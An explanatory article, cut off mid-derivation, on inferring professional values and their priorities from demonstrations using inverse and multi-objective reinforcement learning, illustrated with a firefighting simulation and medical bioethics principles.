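# Inferring Professional Norms and Priorities from Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning

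## What it means to infer a profession's norms from behaviour

Professional codes usually list several goods and leave practitioners to balance them. Inferring a profession's norms from demonstrations means working out that balance from records of what experienced practitioners do, and writing it in a form that a computer can use. The methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program takes a series of actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each. Ordinarily a designer writes the reward and the program learns how to act, but here researchers start from the actions and try to infer the reward. They hope to use the result to train new members of a profession, to assess how someone has acted, and to build software whose decisions are consistent with the same goods.

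In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir start a small simulation with a firefighter at a building that has a moderate fire and four people inside. Visibility is poor, the equipment is not ready, and the firefighter is in perfect health. Citing documents from the Barcelona, Catalan and New York fire services, they give the firefighter two values, professionalism and proximity. Professionalism is agreement with the organisation's rules and principles, which tends to put the firefighter's safety ahead of aggressive tactics. Proximity is an understanding of the community and how the incident affects it, which favours saving lives and property quickly.

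The firefighter can bring people out, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, coordinate with other agencies (which readies the equipment), or assess and plan (which improves visibility). Going in at once serves proximity but risks an injury. Assessing first is exemplary practice, but it keeps four people waiting.

This case distinguishes values, norms and protocols, which talk of "professional norms" tends to conflate. Professionalism and proximity are values, meaning goods that a profession asks its members to honour. A value alone does not settle what to do next. A norm forbids, permits or requires one action in one situation, for instance "do not go in to evacuate while visibility is poor and the equipment is not ready". A protocol, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define it, assigns each action in every situation a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means forbidden, 1 means obligatory, and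 anything between means permitted and more or less strongly recommended.

A priority is how much one value counts against another when they conflict. Every protocol reflects some priority, since its writer had to decide, for example, whether a firefighter should assess the scene first or go straight in. But the writer usually doesn't state that priority in the protocol.

### The fire as a decision process

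To compute with the example, researchers describe it as a Markov decision process. A state is one combination of fire intensity, people inside, equipment, visibility and the firefighter's health. Actions lead from state to state, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the firefighter got there. A reward $R(s,a)$ scores action $a$ in state $s$. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, which makes it formally the same object as a protocol: one only has to read the degree of recommendation as a probability. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total

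$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. This number looks like a technicality, but it carries a judgement about urgency. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set it to 0.7, so a rescue four steps from now counts for about a quarter of a rescue now.

A single reward fixes the balance between values in advance. The multi-objective version of the process leaves that balance open by replacing the single reward with a vector that contains one reward per value. Each policy then has separate totals for professionalism and proximity. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues score two firefighting protocols this way, on a scale from −1 to 1. Under the cautious protocol, the firefighter makes an assessment, contains the fire until it is out and only then evacuates. This protocol scores 0.83 for professionalism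 and 0.12 for proximity. A quick-rescue protocol, which begins with evacuation, scores 0.48 and 0.74.

Neither protocol beats the other on both values. A protocol that scored 0.40 and 0.10 would do worse than both of them on each value, so nobody who cared about these two values would want it. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy improves on it for one value without doing worse on another. For the fire above, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed 50 Pareto-optimal protocols. The calculation can't narrow these down further, and they leave the choice to the organisation's decision-makers.

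The usual way to turn that choice into a number is linear scalarisation, which adds the scores with a weight on each:

$$R = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2.$$

The code left out the priority weights, $w_1$ on professionalism and $w_2$ on proximity, which sum to 1. At equal weights, the quick-rescue protocol scores higher, by roughly 0.61 to 0.48. The cautious protocol scores higher only when $w_1$ exceeds about 0.64.

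Weights express a weaker priority than a ranking does. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the highway, even though it is slower and efficiency has the greater weight. Under this scheme, a large enough gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that this is a strict assumption about how people value things. It is contentious for professional ethics, since many people would say that no gain can make up for breaking a flat prohibition.

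### Why not simply write the weights down?

A fire department could, in principle, choose $w_1$. Organisations already do something similar when they turn a code into protocols. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that this work is laborious, especially when the code contains values that can conflict.

Writing a reward by hand is hard, even for a single task. Abbeel and Ng (2017) use driving as an example in their encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Speed, following distance, lane preference, frequency of lane changes and distance from the curb all trade off against one another, and engineers often spend significant effort adjusting the reward until the best policy under it is the behaviour they wanted. Norms add to this work because a developer must set the exact reward for complying with and for violating every norm that might apply, as Guo, Wang and colleagues point out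 in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*.

The firefighter simulation shows how easily this goes wrong. Assessing and planning earns the full score of 1 for professionalism, but −1 if visibility is already good. Without that exception, an agent rewarded only for professionalism could maximise its score by staying outside and assessing forever.

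Asking experts about their priorities has limits, because people who do something well often cannot say what trade-offs they are making. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of riding a bicycle, which is easy to demonstrate, though hardly anyone could write down what they optimise as they ride. Moral judgement may be similar. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that fast intuitions drive most ethical judgements and that deliberate calculation about one's values plays a smaller part.

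But if firefighters do not weigh values in their heads, it is fair to ask why a weighted sum should describe their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reply that the sum need only reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation, whatever the process behind them. They call this a hypothesis and leave testing it in real-world settings to future work.

### Working backwards from actions to rewards

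Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour which reward it seems to pursue. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives two reasons to solve it. An apprentice program could use the recovered reward to learn a skill from an expert, and a scientist could use it to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Both reasons apply to professional norms, since one wants to know what the profession cares about and also to act on it.

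The input is a set of demonstrations, or trajectories, which are recorded sequences of situations and the expert's actions in them. The learner usually knows the states, actions and transitions and lacks only the reward. It looks for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour as an attempt to earn a high total. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the search by assuming that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, the same form as the weighted sum of values above.

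As a toy example, suppose the two protocols were the only options at the moderate fire, and an observer watches a firefighter assess, contain the fire and then evacuate. If this firefighter chose well by their own priorities, $w_1$ must be at least 0.64, because with any lower weight the quick rescue would have scored higher. On the same assumption, a colleague who goes straight in must have a $w_1$ of at most 0.64. One choice therefore gives only a range of weights. Choices in other situations can narrow that range, though many different rewards may still fit even a long record.

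The inference assumes that the firefighter chose well. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward from a policy requires an assumption about how the two relate. The classical assumption is that the expert acts optimally. If a firefighter makes a mistake because they are tired or misjudge the smoke, this assumption is false, and the learner will treat the mistake as a preference.

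Inferring a norm, and not just a preference, involves a further assumption, because what professionals do can differ from what their profession requires. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the experts they learn from comply with the norms, and they compare the learner to a child picking up manners from well-behaved adults. If a whole crew habitually skips the assessment, the method will recover the habit and cannot mark it as a lapse. Somebody has to make a normative decision about whose behaviour should count as a demonstration.

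### Why not copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses demonstrations to learn which action the expert would take in a given situation. It needs no transition model and no theory of what the expert wants. The Brown slides list simplicity as its advantage and lack of robustness as its main drawback, because the demonstrations cover a limited set of states.

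A clone trained on moderate fires therefore has little data to guide it when it meets a severe one with two people inside. A learner with a reward can still compare the available actions by their consequences. The difference is sharper when the environment changes. If the department buys thermal cameras, so that smoke no longer makes entry more dangerous, the clone will still pause to assess because it learned to do so from the records. A planner with the reward and an updated transition function can work out that the pause no longer protects anyone. Arora and Doshi (2018) argue more generally in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even slight changes in the environment are likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over.

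In their best-known example of the approach, researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

This advantage has limits. Arora and Doshi note that a learned reward may need extending to new states, and applying a reward fitted only to moderate fires to severe ones is guesswork. The computation also grows disproportionately with the size of the problem. Copying may well be good enough where the same few situations recur and little changes.

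The other claimed advantage of a reward is that people can inspect it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object to imitation because nobody can explain the learned behaviour in terms of the ethical principles beneath it. A fire chief who sees $w_1 = 0.8$ can at least disagree with it. But if the recovered reward is one large function from situations to scores, the chief is hardly better off than with the clone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that rewards learned from human feedback generally lack any explicit link to particular values. People can inspect a reward when it is divided into named values and weights, which is a large part of the case for learning them separately.

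### What each value asks for, and how much it counts

The grounding is the set of functions that score how well each action serves each value in a particular domain. For the firefighter, the grounding determines, for example, how professional it is to evacuate through smoke and how much a minute spent planning reduces proximity. The priority weights set how much each score counts. Together, the grounding and the weights represent a value system, which is one person's or group's ranking of courses of action.

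Behaviour alone does not separate weights from groundings well. The firefighter who assesses before going in may give professionalism a high weight. Or the weight may be ordinary and the grounding unusual, because the firefighter believes that going in blind is bad for proximity too, since an injured rescuer cannot bring anyone out. Both explanations predict the same pause, but they would call for different conversations with a supervisor.

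Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore split the work into two tasks with different data. They learn the grounding from pairwise comparisons, in which an expert judges which of two trajectories is better with respect to one value alone. They then use this grounding to infer the weights from trajectories that a particular agent chose. The tasks can also run independently, so a department could establish the grounding by questionnaire and still learn the weights from observed choices.

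The division assumes that colleagues broadly agree on what each value means and differ over how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is plausible for some values in medicine, such as autonomy and beneficence, whose meaning is often set by social agreement. They give fairness as a counterexample, since some people understand it as balanced give and take and others as an equal distribution of workload. Two colleagues who differ in this way disagree about what fairness means rather than how much weight to give it.

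The weights also mean little without their grounding. If someone halved the proximity scores, the weight on proximity would have to double relative to the weight on professionalism for every decision to stay the same.

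## Writing a professional code as rewards that can be traded off

The fire-service documents that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite list other values besides professionalism and proximity, such as teamwork. Services also differ in which values they stress. *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) reports that the Catalan Fire Brigade explicitly prioritises firefighter safety and builds it into its protocols, while many services in Ecuador traditionally praise self-sacrifice and encourage firefighters to go beyond their limits in danger.

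A published code specifies which considerations count, and sometimes which one should usually come first. But a Catalan officer who has read it still doesn't know how much danger is justified to save one trapped person, or when careful planning becomes delay. Osman and colleagues point out that an instruction to fight a fire aggressively may be right in one building and reckless in another that is about to collapse.

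The entries in a code also differ in kind. Integrity is a character trait, following standard procedures is a duty, and saving the greatest number of lives is an outcome. Writing the code as a reward scores them all on a common scale, which suits outcomes much better than duties.

Osman and colleagues propose turning the text into scores in three steps. A department first agrees on what each value means in practice, then ties it to behaviour that an observer could record. For teamwork, this might be passing on news of a change in the fire by radio within a set time. Finally, someone writes a formula for how much each behaviour promotes or undermines the value. They expect the definitions to be hard to agree on. For the firefighter scenario, they chose professionalism and proximity after consulting members of the Catalan brigade, who often see the two values conflict.

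### The four principles of medicine

Medicine has a more standard list of four principles. Beneficence means maximising the patient's benefit, non-maleficence means avoiding or minimising harm, autonomy means respecting the patient's own decisions, and justice means treating everyone fairly. None of the four has a fixed rank above the others. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues use surgery as an example in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*. An operation always does some short-term harm, but the clinician should still put beneficence first if the risk is low and the benefit nearly certain.

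Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues spent several months in 2023 and 2024 trying to write the principles as equations with three doctors from the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. They managed it for beneficence and non-maleficence, which depend on consequences and so can be scored by how a treatment changes a patient's frailty, pain, expected survival, independence in daily tasks and so on. The work was slow, and the equations reflected the views of only three doctors. They next designed a questionnaire for ten doctors and nurses, covering 150 synthetic patient cases. Three participants would judge each case and mark every principle as promoted, demoted or not affected, and a program would then search for the formula that best fits the answers. The paper reports no fitted scores, so it does not yet show that clinicians' answers would yield a usable formula.

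Autonomy was harder because it consists of duties. The doctors named three: inform the patient (unless the patient prefers not to know), respect the patient's wishes about treatment, and do not coerce or persuade. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that misinforming a patient is never acceptable with respect to autonomy. But their suggested formula scores each duty 1 or 0 and adds the weighted scores. With equal weights, a doctor who fully informs a patient and applies no pressure, but then operates against the patient's refusal, would get two thirds of the full score for autonomy, which I doubt many clinicians would accept.

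They found no duties they could write down for justice, because whether a decision is just depends on how similar patients fared, and one patient's record does not contain that information.

### A burning building in numbers

The firefighter simulation is small enough to set out in full. Each state in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' version combines five variables:

- fire intensity (none, low, moderate, high or severe)
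- people inside (0 to 4)
- equipment (ready or not ready)
- visibility (good or poor)
- the firefighter's health (perfect, slightly injured, moderately injured or incapacitated)

This makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. An episode ends when the building is empty and the fire is out, or when the firefighter is incapacitated.

The five actions have deterministic effects. In the scores below, $f$ is the fire intensity as a number and $v$ is 1 for good visibility and 0 for poor.

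| Action | Effect | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | One person fewer inside | $1 - 0.2f - 0.1v$, never below 0 | 1 |
| Contain fire | Intensity falls by 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Aggressive fire suppression | Intensity falls by 2 | 0.6, or 0.3 if the equipment is not ready | 0.5 |
| Coordinate with other agencies | Equipment becomes ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Assess and plan | Visibility becomes good | 1 | −0.5 |

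A pointless action, such as evacuating an empty building or containing a fire that is already out, scores −1 on both values. So does any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated.

In a moderate or worse fire, evacuating lowers the firefighter's health by one level if visibility is poor and the equipment is not ready. Aggressive suppression lowers it by one level if either of these is true. In a severe fire, both actions also leave the equipment not ready.

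These rules contain several judgements that are easy to miss. The fire never grows by itself and waiting harms nobody inside, so delay matters only because some actions have negative proximity scores and the discount factor shrinks later rewards. Injuries short of incapacitation have no score, although professionalism is supposed to put the firefighter's safety first. Proximity, which originally meant understanding the community, now measures how soon people get out. Some loss of meaning is unavoidable when values are turned into scores, but a department ought to see the scores before it adopts the result.

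### Why the best protocols are the Pareto-optimal policies

Researchers on value alignment had defined how well a protocol agrees with a value without reference to reinforcement learning. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, with discounting, the two frameworks pick out the same protocols. The proof is short. They define the alignment of one path with value $i$ as a weighted average of its action scores:

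$$A_i(\text{path}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights on the steps add up to 1, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. The alignment of a protocol $\pi$ is the average of this quantity over all the paths the protocol could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Since $1-\gamma$ is a constant, it comes out of the average, leaving

$$A_i(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,v_i(\pi),$$

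where $v_i(\pi)$ is the ordinary expected total reward for value $i$. Multiplying every total by the same positive number never changes which of two is larger. So one protocol beats another on a value exactly when the corresponding policy does, and the Pareto-optimal protocols are the Pareto-optimal policies.

The theorem requires the Markov property from the previous section. Suppose a norm forbids anyone to enter before reporting to the incident commander. The five variables do not record whether the firefighter has reported, so the modeller would have to add a sixth. The theorem also takes the scores as given. It shows that existing algorithms will find the best protocols for those scores, but it is no evidence that the scores capture professionalism.

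The algorithm, Pareto multi-objective value iteration, keeps a set of score vectors for every state. It works backwards from later states to earlier ones and discards any vector that another one dominates. This gives the scores of the 50 Pareto-optimal protocols but not their actions. To recover the actions for a chosen vector, a second procedure looks for the first action that reproduces it when combined with a stored vector for the next state. For the protocol with the most proximity, evacuation reproduced the vector exactly, aggressive suppression missed it by 0.21, and the other actions missed by more.

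*Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler method for hospitals. For each patient state, it finds the actions that are Pareto-optimal on the four medical principles, lets the user pick one, and makes that action obligatory in that state. The paper offers no experimental results. The method would be safe for single decisions, but treatment often comes in sequences, and judging each step separately can rule out the first step of a good sequence. Applied to the fire, the same filter would reject aggressive suppression at the start, because evacuation scores higher on both values (0.4 against 0.3, and 1 against 0.5). Yet by the published rules, suppressing first, then evacuating all four people and containing the remaining fire scores 0.56 for professionalism and 0.69 for proximity, and no protocol with a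 fixed action for each state beats it on both.

### Two protocols worked through

From the starting state, the cautious protocol takes one assessment, three rounds of containment and four evacuations. With $\gamma = 0.7$, its professionalism is

$$0.3\,[\,1 + 0.8(0.7+0.49+0.343) + 0.9(0.240+0.168+0.118+0.082)\,] \approx 0.3 \times 2.77 \approx 0.83,$$

and its proximity is

$$0.3\,[\,-0.5 + 0.2(0.7+0.49+0.343) + 1(0.240+0.168+0.118+0.082)\,] \approx 0.3 \times 0.41 \approx 0.12.$$

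The low proximity comes mostly from the discount. By the time the fourth person is out, a rescue counts for only 8% as much as it would have at the start.

The quick-rescue protocol scores 0.48 and 0.74 and is the most proximity-aligned of the 50. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not give its full sequence of actions, but this one reproduces both scores: evacuate two people, contain the fire, evacuate the other two, contain the fire again and suppress what remains. The firefighter ends up moderately injured.

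The 0.64 threshold from the previous section comes from comparing the two weighted totals. The cautious protocol wins when

$$0.83w_1 + 0.12(1-w_1) > 0.48w_1 + 0.74(1-w_1).$$

This simplifies to $0.35w_1 > 0.62(1-w_1)$, or $w_1 > 0.62/0.97 \approx 0.64$.

That threshold depends on the discount factor as well as on the two values. If $\gamma$ were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the same two sequences would have equal total reward when professionalism's weight was about 0.43. Choosing the cautious protocol would then show only that a firefighter gives professionalism more than 0.43 of the total weight. The figure of 0.7 is a choice that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not derive from any fire service's documents. For an actual service, I would want the people responsible for the weights to be responsible for the discount factor too.

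### Where hand-written scores slip

In the calculation above, each evacuation takes place with no fire and good visibility, and scores 0.9 for professionalism. The formula subtracts 0.1 for good visibility, because it includes the term $-0.1v$ and $v$ is 1 when visibility is good. However, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the intended reduction as one for poor visibility, and Osman and colleagues state that an evacuation with no fire and good knowledge of the situation should score 1.

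The sign seems to be reversed in the simulation itself, not just in the printed formula, because the quick-rescue path reaches 0.48 only if evacuating in poor visibility carries no penalty. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues repeat the formula in their larger version of the building, which has 1,200 states and adds actions for moving between floors. They then train a network to recover these scores and measure its success against the same formula. This test can't catch the error, because a network that learned it perfectly would be rated fully accurate.

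Correcting the sign raises the cautious protocol's professionalism to 0.85 and lowers the quick rescue's to 0.41. The threshold between them moves from 0.64 to 0.58. So a sign error in one small term of the grounding changes what an observer may conclude from the same behavior about a firefighter's priorities.

The fire levels have a similar problem. If "none" is 0 and the levels count up from there, "moderate" is 2, and Osman and colleagues say that containment turns a moderate fire into a low one. But the worked path starts at 3 and needs three rounds of containment. In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' version, injuries begin at 3 and a severe fire is 5, which leaves five named levels on a scale with six numbers. Starting at 2 would save the cautious firefighter one step and raise proximity from 0.12 to 0.18.

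The injury rules have also changed. Osman and colleagues subtract one level of health for poor knowledge or unready equipment and another for a moderate or worse fire. Under that wording, the second evacuation of the quick rescue would incapacitate the firefighter. The rules printed by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues permit a path with slightly more proximity than their reported maximum. On this path, the firefighter evacuates, suppresses the fire, evacuates three times and suppresses again, for 0.46 and 0.75. The discrepancy would disappear if suppression in the actual simulation removed two levels of health when visibility and equipment were both lacking.

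None of this is alarming in what its designers call a toy problem. But the problem has only five actions and two values, and several careful people worked on it. A real protocol has far more places where a sign could be wrong.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

The 0.64 threshold holds only if the cautious protocol and the quick rescue are the only options. Here are the scores of some other options, calculated by hand from the rules of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues and given to three decimals because some differences are small.

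| Protocol | Sequence | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Assess, contain ×3, evacuate ×4 | 0.832 | 0.124 |
| Containment first | Contain ×3, evacuate ×4 | 0.786 | 0.392 |
| Late coordination | Assess, contain ×3, evacuate ×3, coordinate, evacuate | 0.838 | 0.115 |
| No injuries | Contain, evacuate ×4, contain, suppress | 0.610 | 0.620 |
| Quick rescue | Evacuate ×2, contain, evacuate ×2, contain, suppress | 0.477 | 0.742 |

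Containment first is the cautious protocol without the assessment. It has slightly less professionalism and three times the proximity, so an agent that weighs rewards linearly prefers the cautious protocol only if $w_1$ is above about 0.85. Late coordination is odder because the firefighter, with the fire out and three people safe, stops to prepare equipment before fetching the last person. The firefighter does this because coordinating earns 0.5 for professionalism whether or not anyone needs the equipment. The same agent prefers the cautious protocol to late coordination only if $w_1$ is below about 0.63.

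No number is both above 0.85 and below 0.63, so no set of weights makes the cautious protocol the best choice, even though it is Pareto-optimal among protocols that fix one action for each state. Correcting the sign of the visibility term changes the two limits to 0.75 and 0.67, but still no number satisfies both.

This is a general limitation of weighted sums. If we plot every protocol as a point, with professionalism on one axis and proximity on the other, each choice of weights corresponds to a straight line at some angle. Finding the best protocol means pushing the line outwards until it touches the last point. That point always lies on the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. No choice of weights can therefore select a Pareto-optimal protocol that lies inside the hull, in a dent between two others.

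One reply is that the dents contain nothing worth choosing. Suppose a department used containment first in one fire out of ten, chosen at random, and late coordination in the rest. Its averages would be about 0.833 and 0.142, better than the cautious protocol on both values. If only long-run averages matter, a department that can randomise has no reason to want the cautious protocol. I find this convincing for a delivery company and much less so for a fire service, where one purpose of a protocol is to treat people in the same danger alike, and where a chief could not easily justify a death to a family by citing the average.

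Because of the dent, no weights can fully explain the behaviour of a firefighter who faithfully follows the cautious protocol. A learner that assumes a weighted sum will have to attribute part of this behaviour to error.

Absolute duties cause a different difficulty. Suppose breaking a rule costs 0.5 on professionalism and gains 1 on proximity. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum obeys the rule only when $w_1$ is above 2/3. The threshold rises to 8/9 for a gain of 4 and to about 0.95 for a gain of 10. A weight below 1 can rule out every violation only if the possible gain is bounded, and the designer has to know that bound in advance to choose the weight.

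A very large weight also affects decisions where nobody is considering breaking a rule. At $w_1 = 0.95$, the best protocol in the simulation is late coordination. The designer wanted the weight to rule out reckless entry, but it also leaves the last occupant waiting for equipment that serves no purpose.

### Prohibitions and strict orderings

A hard constraint implements a duty by removing the forbidden action from the options, as a prohibitive norm does. A set of norms leaves a world with fewer transitions, in which one can look for Pareto-optimal protocols.

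A rule against any action that injures the firefighter excludes both evacuation and aggressive suppression at the start of the moderate fire. The remaining protocol most aligned with proximity is the "no injuries" one in the table, which contains the fire once and then brings everybody out. Compared with the quick rescue, it lowers proximity by about 0.12 and raises professionalism by about 0.13. This comparison is helpful for discussing a prohibition because the department can see what it gives up in each scenario without having to say how many rescues an injury is worth.

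A constraint may also apply to a total instead of a single action. If the department requires a total of at least 0.83 for professionalism and then maximizes proximity, it gets the cautious protocol, which no weights could select. But a minimum total still allows a bad act if enough good ones offset it. To ensure that a doctor never misinforms a patient, the constraint must apply to the action itself.

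Strict (lexicographic) orderings rank the values so that a lower value matters only when options tie on every value above it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe earlier agents that follow a complete ranking of values and a set of norms while pursuing their own goals. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues place in this line of work, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) design environments in which an agent learns to respect several moral values alongside its individual objective.

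A ranking requires no weights and resembles what a service means when it says that safety comes first. But exact ties are rare when scores are finely graded, so the lower-ranked value hardly ever affects the choice. If professionalism strictly outranks proximity, the firefighter must choose late coordination over containment first, giving up 0.277 of proximity to gain 0.052 of professionalism. They must even choose it over the cautious protocol, where the gain in professionalism is 0.006. I don't think anyone who writes "safety first" in a code means this. They more likely mean that safety must reach an acceptable level before other things count, which is a constraint with a threshold.

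Two constraints can conflict and leave no permitted action, whereas a weighted sum would still select an action, even if a poor one. Constraints are also wrong for goods that come in degrees. A flat prohibition on harming patients would rule out all surgery, since every operation does some harm.

The medical principles therefore seem to need both approaches. Benefit and harm are matters of degree, and clinicians are supposed to weigh them. The duty to respect a refusal works better as a limit on which treatments are compared. This distinction also matters when deciding whether to break a protocol. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that measures of alignment could help medical staff make that decision. That is reasonable if the protocol is a summary of trade-offs that fits the patient badly, but a high total score is no reason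 to break a protocol that exists to protect the patient's right to refuse.

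## Learning what each value asks for from expert comparisons

Hand-written scores are slow to produce and easy to get wrong, so a department may prefer to learn the grounding from its experts. It could record what they do, but such a record contains little information about the options they did not choose.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who can choose between actions a, b and c and always chooses a. Any reward that gives a the highest score fits these choices, whether b scores just below a and c far below, or the reverse. Observing more of the same choices would not show how the expert ranks b against c.

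In the burning building, a firefighter who cared only about professionalism would begin by assessing, which scores 1 for professionalism. Containing the fire scores 0.8 and evacuating scores 0.4, but the firefighter would make the same first choice if those two scores were swapped. The difference between them matters once proximity also counts. Assessing scores −0.5 for proximity, so a firefighter who values both may well be choosing between containing and evacuating, and the first firefighter's recorded choice doesn't show how professional each of those is.

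Demonstrations of professionalism would also have to come from someone who pursued only professionalism, and real firefighters don't work that way. With comparisons, an instructor can judge which of two mediocre trajectories was more professional without considering how quickly people got out.

### From two ratings to a reward

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted an earlier method that learns from statements of which trajectory is better. In their version, the expert also indicates how much better it is. The procedure is the same for every value, so professionalism can serve as the example.

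The alignment of a trajectory $\tau$ with professionalism is the sum of the scores of its actions, $A(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)$. Unlike the totals in the previous section, this sum has no discount. For two trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$, the strength of preference is

$$y=\frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)}+e^{A(\tau')}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(A(\tau)-A(\tau'))}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to model paired comparisons. A $y$ of 0.5 means that the trajectories are equally professional, and a $y$ close to 1 means that $\tau$ is much more professional. Statisticians normally interpret $y$ as the probability that a fallible judge picks $\tau$, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat it as a fixed measure of how much better $\tau$ is.

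Experts don't know the totals in the formula. Where exact strengths are unavailable, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking for ratings and using those instead. Suppose an instructor rates one trajectory 4 for professionalism and another 3. Then

$$y=\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^3}\approx\frac{54.6}{54.6+20.1}\approx 0.73.$$

Ratings of 2 and 1 would give the same $y$, because only the difference counts.

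A neural network then learns a score for each single action. Its inputs are the features of the situation and the action taken, and its output is a number between −1 and 1. Adding the outputs along each trajectory gives two learned totals, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a prediction $p$. The cross-entropy loss measures how far $p$ is from the expert's $y$:

$$-\left[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right].$$

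Before training, the network might give both trajectories the same total, so that $p=0.5$ and the loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the totals is $p-y=-0.23$, so gradient descent widens the difference. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.58 when the totals differ by 1, just as the ratings do. (The update line in the published algorithm has the opposite sign and would make the loss grow. Given the results, this is presumably a misprint.)

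One comparison cannot show which actions made the better trajectory more professional. The network can only learn this from many comparisons in which the same actions appear alongside different ones. Proximity then has a separate network, trained on its own comparisons.

### Why a plain yes or no falls short

If the instructor says only that the first trajectory is more professional, the label is $y=1$. The loss is 0.31 when the learned totals differ by 1 and 0.007 when they differ by 5, and it keeps falling as the difference grows. The instructor's answer doesn't specify how large the difference should be, so the spread of the scores will depend on the limits of the network and the length of training, and it may differ between professionalism and proximity.

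This does no harm if a department only wants to rank trajectories by professionalism, but it causes problems when someone adds the values up. If training halved the professionalism scores and left the proximity scores unchanged, the threshold of 0.64 between the cautious protocol and the quick rescue would rise to 0.78. A firefighter who chose the cautious protocol would then appear more committed to professionalism only because of how training happened to scale the scores.

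An observer who knew about the shrinkage could correct the weights, but uneven distortion is harder to repair. For example, three trajectories with professionalism totals of 3, 2 and 0 produce the same yes-or-no answers as three with totals of 3, 0.1 and 0, and changing the weights cannot make these two groundings equivalent.

In principle, a preference strength $y$ determines the exact difference between two trajectories' totals, $A(\tau)-A(\tau')=\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$. Ratings are a cruder substitute because two ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4, while totals over a long trajectory can differ by much more. In the simulation, an incapacitated firefighter never recovers and scores −1 at every remaining step, so one early mistake in a run of 50 actions can lower the total by more than 40 points. Asking people for $y$ directly would not help, since they would have to distinguish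 0.9997 from 0.99995 to express differences of 8 and 10. Comparing short stretches of work, where totals stay close together, would probably give more usable answers.

A point on the rating scale must also mean the same thing for every value. If an instructor uses the whole scale for professionalism but never goes below 3 for proximity, the proximity scores will be compressed, and the weights will be wrong in the same way as with yes-or-no answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not test ratings in their experiments.

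They also mention building $y$ from several people's answers. If 73 of 100 instructors prefer the first trajectory, $y$ could be 0.73. But a vote share measures how many instructors prefer a trajectory, not how strongly they prefer it. If all 100 prefer the first trajectory because of the same tiny advantage, $y$ would be 1.

### What perfect answers can recover

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about learned rewards. The first assumes exact strengths and a network that has reached the minimum of its loss.

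Under these conditions, the learned totals equal the true ones up to a constant,

$$\hat R(\tau)=R(\tau)+C,$$

for every trajectory in the data. Each answer fixes the difference between two totals. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, then A must beat C by 3, even if nobody compared them. A chain of comparisons therefore has to link all the trajectories, since two unconnected groups could each have their own constant. The network must also be flexible enough to represent the true reward. Nothing follows about trajectories outside the data.

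The constant is harmless because of the next result, which concerns the weighted sum of several values. Suppose the learned reward vector is a stretched and shifted copy of the true one, $\hat{\mathbf R}(\tau)=b\,\mathbf R(\tau)+\mathbf K$, where the stretch $b$ is positive. For any weights $\mathbf w$,

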